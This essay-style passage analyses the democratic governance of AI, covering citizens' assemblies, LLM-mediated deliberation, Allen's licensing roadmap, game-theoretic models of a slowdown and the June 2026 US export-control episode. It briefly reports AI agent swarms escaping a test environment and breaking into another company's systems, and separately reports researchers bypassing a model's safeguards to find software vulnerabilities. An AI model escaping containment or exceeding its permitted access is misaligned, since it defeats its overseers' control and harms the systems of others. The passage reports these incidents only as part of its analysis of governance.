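Meta's forums came closest to deliberation, because participants talked to one another. In December 2022, by Meta's count, 6,488 people from 32 countries took part in a forum on how far platform owners are responsible for bullying in virtual reality. They met online in small groups, and simple software divided the speaking time. A second forum, on generative AI, had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. People who had never used ChatGPT were generally more cautious about chatbots than those who had, but discussion usually narrowed the gap (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab 2024). A consultation by chatbot would collect only users' views, without such discussion to correct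 the result.

All three trials gathered input and left the companies to decide what to do with it. Recursive Public, one of the teams OpenAI funded, let participants set their own priorities but could not commit OpenAI to acting on them.

### Why obey people chosen by lot?

Cristina Lafont objects to making everyone else obey an assembly's decisions. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) calls deference "politically blind" when people have no reason to expect the decision-maker to decide as they would if they were well informed. Voters can avoid this by electing someone who shares their values, but a person who opposes AGI has no such assurance about 150 strangers. The public's ability to take the assembly's power away later doesn't solve this problem. Lafont says that people who let a dictator decide everything would not be living in a democracy, even if they could revoke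 the arrangement.

Landemore's evidence suggests that an assembly's decisions are fairly predictable. The Irish assembly's vote on abortion was close to the referendum result, and pollsters found majority support for 13 of the French climate convention's 14 main proposals. In the Great National Debate, 12 of 18 regional assemblies called for a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition, though they were not fully independent because organisers first showed them an hour-long presentation of the debate's results so far.

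Lafont would object even if an assembly matched majority opinion perfectly, because she thinks deferring to a majority of all citizens can be just as blind. Her standard is demanding, since elections also leave people under governments they voted against. But the losing side in an election can spend the next few years trying to persuade voters, and it cannot persuade assembly members who have not yet been chosen by lot. Lafont would use assemblies to inform public debate instead of deciding for the public. Landemore's 2026 plan comes closer to this than *Open Democracy* does, because it includes referendums and has no legal force. In *Can We Save Democracy?*, Nwanevu (2026) similarly argues that Landemore's wider programme would disempower ordinary citizens as well as politicians.

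The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *There's a model for democratizing AI*, objects that assemblies leave out organised groups. Drawing on his colleague Hahrie Han, he argues that people often don't know what they want from an unfamiliar policy, and that unions, parties and campaign groups help them work out their interests and then fight for them. His model is the Hollywood actors' strike of 2023, which won concessions from the studios on the use of AI, whereas an assembly could only have recommended them.

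Organised groups also have drawbacks. A union bargains for its members, and many people AI will affect have no union. Bargaining can also be slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how American patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. The result was widely praised but took 20 years. Assemblies could reach people no group represents, and unions and parties could then press companies to act on the assemblies' conclusions.

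### Language models between the people and the result

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, should be kept out of formal democratic decisions. They say that people who lose a vote can see how they lost, but if a model writes the consensus, people cannot inspect or repeat the procedure, so they have less reason to accept the outcome. When the stakes are high, people would also try to manipulate the model. Everyone may approve a statement only because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement. Lazar and Manuali add that when models summarise long material, they often miss rare but important points, such as a minority's warning that a policy would harm it. That weakness may have shrunk since 2024, but better summaries would not make the procedure easier to inspect.

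They see more promise for language models in informal public debate, such as moderating discussions or helping people find information. The chatbot consultation could fit there if its draft were only a contribution to debate. But Landemore also intends the draft as a fallback if time runs out, in which case models would have written the final text. She suggests having several models draft it together, which might leave a record of the positions considered and abandoned, but she admits that a few companies would still control all the models.

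The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, partly meets Lazar and Manuali's objection. Participants write down their opinions, and one model drafts many possible group statements. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a fixed voting rule picks the winner. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and groups ended up less divided. People can inspect the voting rule but not the predicted rankings. The revised statements also tended to give minorities more weight than their share of the group. Some people would welcome this, but it is a political choice that the designers had not made openly.

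Newer evidence is less encouraging for the chatbot consultation. In a 2026 experiment, Anthis and colleagues asked 746 people to divide a budget for AI safety, using three formats. In the first, people discussed the budget themselves with AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed them and argued on their behalf. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves, and they liked the third format least, which is the one most like Landemore's first tier.

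In the same study's simulations, agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write more or cooperate less, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on four rival models. If people sent agents to deliberate for them, their influence would therefore be unequal, depending partly on how well they wrote prompts and which company's product they used. When the researchers had agents write policies in ordinary prose, the simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Real disagreement appeared only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget. This supports Lazar and Manuali's worry about vague statements, which would also apply to a draft constitution because it would be written in ordinary prose.

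The models' values could also distort the draft. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries. Some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the world. Using several models to write the draft would not remove a bias they share. People in the later tiers might catch it, but only if they could compare the draft with a sample of the original answers.

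The companies would run the first tier and hold its data, even though the public would be advising on how to govern those companies. Landemore wants the UN to guarantee that the companies do not end up owning the process they start. But they would already have shaped the questions and the first draft by the time the UN's assembly met. An independent body could write the questions and receive the raw answers from the start, but one that is ready might be hard to find. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

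### What an assembly could competently decide

Whether ordinary people know enough to govern AI depends on what they have to decide. Anthis and colleagues report that swarms of AI agents have several times escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. When this happens, engineers must find the cause quickly, using technical details that may be dangerous to publish. A citizens' assembly could not do that work, and it would meet too slowly to choose the emergency response.

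An assembly could, however, have decided beforehand how much risk of an escape is acceptable in return for the benefits of such agents, and what officials may shut down without asking anyone. Afterwards, it could review whether the company and the officials had kept to those limits. Both tasks require judgement about what people owe one another, and an assembly would have time to deliberate about them.

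The tasks are not fully separate, because members need some estimate of the risk to say how much of it is acceptable. Experts' estimates of the risk from AGI differ enormously, so whoever picks the experts can steer the result. An assembly would need the power to call its own witnesses, including ones who disagree with each other.

Participants in Anthropic's pilot runs gave confused answers, but they had no briefing and no discussion, so their answers do not show that the public is incapable of deliberating about AI. The chatbot consultation would ask people much larger questions, also without briefing or discussion. Landemore suggests that AI could explain technical issues to each citizen in a way that suits them, but in her first tier the explanations would come from the companies' own models.

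## How public decisions would bind AI companies: Danielle Allen's programme and its critics

A citizens' assembly may decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, but a company with billions at stake has little reason to comply unless someone can force it to. Danielle Allen would rely on government agencies, including one that licenses AI laboratories. She would also reform elections so that these agencies answer to the public. Landemore relies on reputation and on building enough trust between rivals for them to slow down together.

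### Power-sharing liberalism

Philosophers often divide freedoms into negative liberties, such as privacy and freedom of conscience, which protect people from interference, and positive liberties, such as voting and standing for office, which let them take part in governing. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) point out that existing rules on technology mostly protect negative liberties. In her 2023 book *Justice by Means of Democracy*, Allen set out power-sharing liberalism, a theory in which the two are equally important.

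The *Roadmap* begins with the claim that technology should advance human flourishing. People flourish only if they can direct their own lives. Because everyone lives under rules that other people help to make, directing one's own life includes helping to make those rules, which requires democracy. It also requires an economy that gives people productive work, which Allen and her co-authors value as a source of power as well as income.

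If AI made everyone richer and healthier while a few executives took over decisions that voters and workers used to make, a regulator who looked only for injuries, privacy breaches and discrimination might find nothing wrong. On Allen's theory, however, people would have lost a share of power they were owed. The theory does not specify how they should exercise that share, and an elected legislature might be enough.

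Allen also objects to what the companies are trying to build. *How AI Fails Us*, which she wrote with several co-authors, criticised the pursuit of autonomous machine intelligence and called for technology that helps people cooperate. She explained her objection in Gultasli's interview *Prof. Allen* (European Center for Populism Studies, 2026). The companies assume human intelligence is a single thing that machines can copy and then overtake, whereas Allen thinks both human and machine intelligence come in many varieties. She may be right, but this does not make AGI less likely, because a company can build systems that outperform people at one kind of task after another, whatever it believes about intelligence.

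### Two dangers to democracy

Allen and the economist Glen Weyl, in *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, describe two ways AI could damage democracy. The first is collapse, in which deepfakes, misinformation and failing identity systems could destroy the shared information that voters and institutions need to make decisions. The second, which they call "singularity", is the concentration of power among those who control capital, data and surveillance.

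A remedy for one danger can make the other worse. A government could fight deepfakes by checking everyone's identity online, but it would then hold a record of who said what. Making powerful models freely available would weaken the largest companies, but would also help people who produce fakes. Allen's programme therefore needs public institutions that are strong enough to control AI but remain under public control.

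### The *Roadmap*'s six tasks

The *Roadmap* divides the government of AI into six tasks:

1. Preventing harm from the production and use of AI. Existing agencies would enforce consumer, labour, health and anti-discrimination law, and a new AI regulatory body would coordinate them.
2. Detecting and controlling new capabilities. The new body would license laboratories, while the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security would test models independently.
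3. Blocking bad actors. Governments would share information about security incidents, and developers would test their models against attack and help people identify synthetic content.
4. Steering AI towards public goods. Governments would pay for research that companies have little commercial reason to do.
5. Building expertise in government. Universities with many technical graduates would expect them to spend part of their careers in national service, and agencies' AI staff would include people with training in ethics.
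6. Strengthening democratic control. The reforms include ranked-choice or approval voting, non-partisan primaries and more civic education.

The most forceful proposal, part of the second task, would require a laboratory to hold a licence for research on models that it expects to have new capabilities. The regulator could therefore intervene before a dangerous model existed. Licensed laboratories would have to evaluate models throughout training and meet security standards, and the regulator would set criteria for release. The government would also buy its own computing power, because it could not test models independently on the companies' hardware.

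Allen and colleagues proposed licensing because they saw a gap in the EU's AI Act. The version they assessed regulated particular uses, such as scanning job applicants' CVs, and largely left the underlying technology alone. President Biden's 2023 executive order went further by requiring companies with large amounts of computing power to register with the Commerce Department, but it did not let the department license them. The *Roadmap* argues for licensing only in its main text. In its list of key recommendations, it calls more vaguely for "oversight" of frontier laboratories.

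The *Roadmap* mentions citizens' assemblies only briefly, as one experiment that AI companies might try, alongside putting representative members of the public on their boards. Ordinary people would govern AI mainly by electing the politicians who oversee the agencies. Himmelreich recommends a similar approach as an alternative to "democratising AI".

Microsoft is one of five funders of the network that produced the *Roadmap*, and a licensing system would affect it. This does not show that Microsoft influenced the proposals. Licensing could help large companies, which can handle the paperwork more easily than small rivals, but the *Roadmap* also recommends using anti-monopoly law, which would not help them.

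### Repairing the government that would do the enforcing

By 2026, Allen no longer thought the United States was able to do this work. She told Gultasli that Europe's data-protection law and AI Act prove that democracies can regulate technology companies. She said the American failure is political and need not be permanent. She wants a new era of trust-busting, like the one that broke up industrial monopolies in the early twentieth century.

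She also compares today's companies to the East India Company, which Britain allowed to grow until the government could no longer control it. Elon Musk's satellites give him a similar ability to intervene in geopolitics. Allen expects a hard struggle but thinks nation-states can win it, because people live in particular places and care about the communities there.

Breaking up a company does not give the public a say in what the smaller companies build, so Allen depends on the electoral reforms in the sixth task to do that. The *Roadmap* also mentions secret campaign money and voter suppression as problems to fix, since agencies can act for the public only if the public can direct them.

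Public opinion on the pace of AI suggests that the electoral system currently cannot turn the public's views into policy. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown anyway. This does not prove that the electoral system is at fault, because the polls recorded quick answers to differently worded questions, and voters may care more about other issues. If it is at fault, Allen's reforms would need to come first, but the politicians who would have to pass them won office under the existing rules, and changing those rules could take longer than building AGI.

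### A charter without a court

Landemore's plan for a global AI charter could go ahead without waiting for electoral reform. She says the charter would bind governments and companies only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments could invoke it, campaigners could cite it, and anyone who ignored it would damage their reputation. She adds some material penalties for those who refused to take part, who could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power.

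Landemore admits that countries violate the Universal Declaration daily, but argues that even a weak norm gives a coalition something to organise around, which is more than exists now. However, she expects the charter to gain weight over decades, and the consultation is meant to be quick because there may be only a few years to act. The material penalties could work faster, but the United States and its companies control much of the computing power and advanced chip supply. A charter that relied on withholding chips and computing power would be weakest against the countries and companies it most needed to restrain.

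### Slowing down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to be improved more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly agreed. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and formerly its first digital minister, argue that the executives' agreement will not end the race. The American and Chinese governments each fear giving the other an advantage, and American companies and officials use that fear to argue against binding rules at home.

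Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory named after a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They would all rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that another will.

An example with invented payoffs shows how much trust this requires. Suppose two companies each choose between restraint and racing. If both show restraint, each gets 4. A company that shows restraint alone gets 0, and a company that races gets 3 whatever its rival does. If a company thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *p*, its own restraint is worth 4*p* on average, which is more than 3 only if *p* is above 75 per cent. If each company puts that probability at 70 per cent, both would race and get 3, although each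 would have got 4 if both had shown restraint.

Allen's trust-busting could make a voluntary slowdown harder, because the more rivals a company has, the surer it must be that each will hold back. If a slowdown needs all of five rivals to hold back, and their choices are independent, a company must be about 94 per cent sure of each to be 75 per cent sure of them all (0.75^(1/5) ≈ 0.944).

Landemore and Tang think trust depends on verification and on a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival government. They would prefer the witness to be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. Its independence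 might make it more credible, but its members could not inspect data centres themselves and would depend on inspectors whom Washington and Beijing were willing to admit.

Better verification would not be enough if a lead were worth more than a joint slowdown. Suppose racing is worth 5 to a company when its rival holds back and 3 when the rival also races. If *p* is the probability the company assigns to its rival holding back, racing is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*. Restraint is worth 4*p*, which is less at every value of *p*, so the company would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A fine of 2 for racing would make restraint the better choice whenever *p* exceeded 50 per cent, and a fine of more than 3 would make it better whatever the rival did.

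Landemore and Tang deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. But the outcome depends on what the people in charge believe. Amodei's proposal fits the stag hunt. According to Hendrix, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests Trump thinks a lead is worth more than a joint slowdown. Law and trust, the two routes to compliance, may therefore suit different races. Law can end a race between companies even if each wants to win, because their government can fine them. Countries can't fine each other in the same way, so they depend much more on trust.

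### Binding power without the public

In June 2026, the American government showed how quickly a state can make an AI company comply. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary testing framework and disclaimed any power to license models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. On 12 June, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone.

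The government was responding to a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic built a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but if it is correct, the order did little to keep the capability from attackers. Cody (2026) also argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

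OpenAI then limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The administration approved a general release in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, which Congress never explicitly authorised. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. The administration finished its "voluntary" framework in August but kept it secret. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

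The secrecy fails Lazar's publicity requirement, even if the government was right to worry about the models. Conner points out that an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but would make the power temporary and require public disclosure and court review. He would also consider letting Congress override the decision. Congress already has two bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

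### Legal force and public power

On Ovadya and colleagues' zero-to-five scale of public power, the routes stand as follows:

| Route | Who decides | What a company risks by refusing | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore's charter | Chatbot users, then citizens' assemblies | Reputation, joint research, access to chips | 1 |
| Landemore and Tang's joint slowdown | Companies and governments, with an assembly as witness | Its rivals resume racing | 1, or 3 if they bind themselves in advance |
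| Allen and colleagues' licence | A regulator under elected politicians | Its right to do the research | 0, unless citizens take part in the regulator's decisions |
| The June 2026 order | The executive branch | Legal penalties | 0 |

The scale measures public power and ignores legal force, so it ranks the charter above the licence even though only the licence could stop a company. It also puts the licence at the same level as the June order, although a licensing law would come with published rules and a legislature's approval.

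A legislature could combine legal force with public power by requiring a citizens' assembly to decide before the regulator licensed any model above a certain capability. That would be level four, because a binding process would start automatically. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving a process more power is risky if its participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, since the authority could be stuck with a bad decision. They suggest that a binding decision could expire after two years, or when a model passes a particular test.

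### The case against state enforcement

A government that can block a product can also demand favours for approving it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could use this power over AI companies to restrict free speech. Conner, whose politics are different, has a similar fear. Courts and disclosure would help, but a company that needs approval for its next model may comply rather than sue.

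AGI would make this danger greater. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could give a government unprecedented powers of surveillance and control. But if private groups had AGI and the government could not keep up, the government could lose the ability to govern. Lazar also worries about centralising authority in the name of safety. These are good reasons to limit a regulator's powers, but not to do without one, since a state that is too weak also threatens liberty. Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping people in control of official decisions and using technology that protects privacy.

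Critics also say the law is too slow. Ovadya and colleagues think companies can act faster than regulators and know more about their own systems, so they want democratic processes inside companies as well as governments. According to Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mainly because AI was doing more of the work. Yet the American government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. Governments can act quickly when an official decides alone, but involving the public takes time. Having assemblies set limits on officials in advance, as *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* also suggests, would reduce the delay. Congress could also exempt a regulator from some procedural rules, but those rules often give outsiders their chance to object.

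Restrictions have drawbacks even when they work. The June order took both models away from law-abiding users for more than two weeks, and Anthropic's new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. A regulator is also likely to be too cautious, because people will blame it for an accident but may never hear of a medicine that arrived late. The *Roadmap* answers that AI policy should give as much attention to opportunities as to harms. Its fourth task would fund useful research, but that would not make up for wrongly blocking a good model. Expiry dates would limit the damage from such mistakes.

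The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releasing models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing ones. Ovadya and colleagues reply that people want democracies to stay ahead to protect democratic values, and that governing AI democratically puts those values into practice. That is true, but it doesn't address the danger of an authoritarian state gaining a decisive lead. Allen and colleagues propose an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it would work only if the leading countries joined.

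A legislature could reduce the risk by applying its limits only while inspections confirm that other countries are also holding back. Its own companies would all face the same rule. But a foreign government could end the slowdown at any time by refusing inspections.
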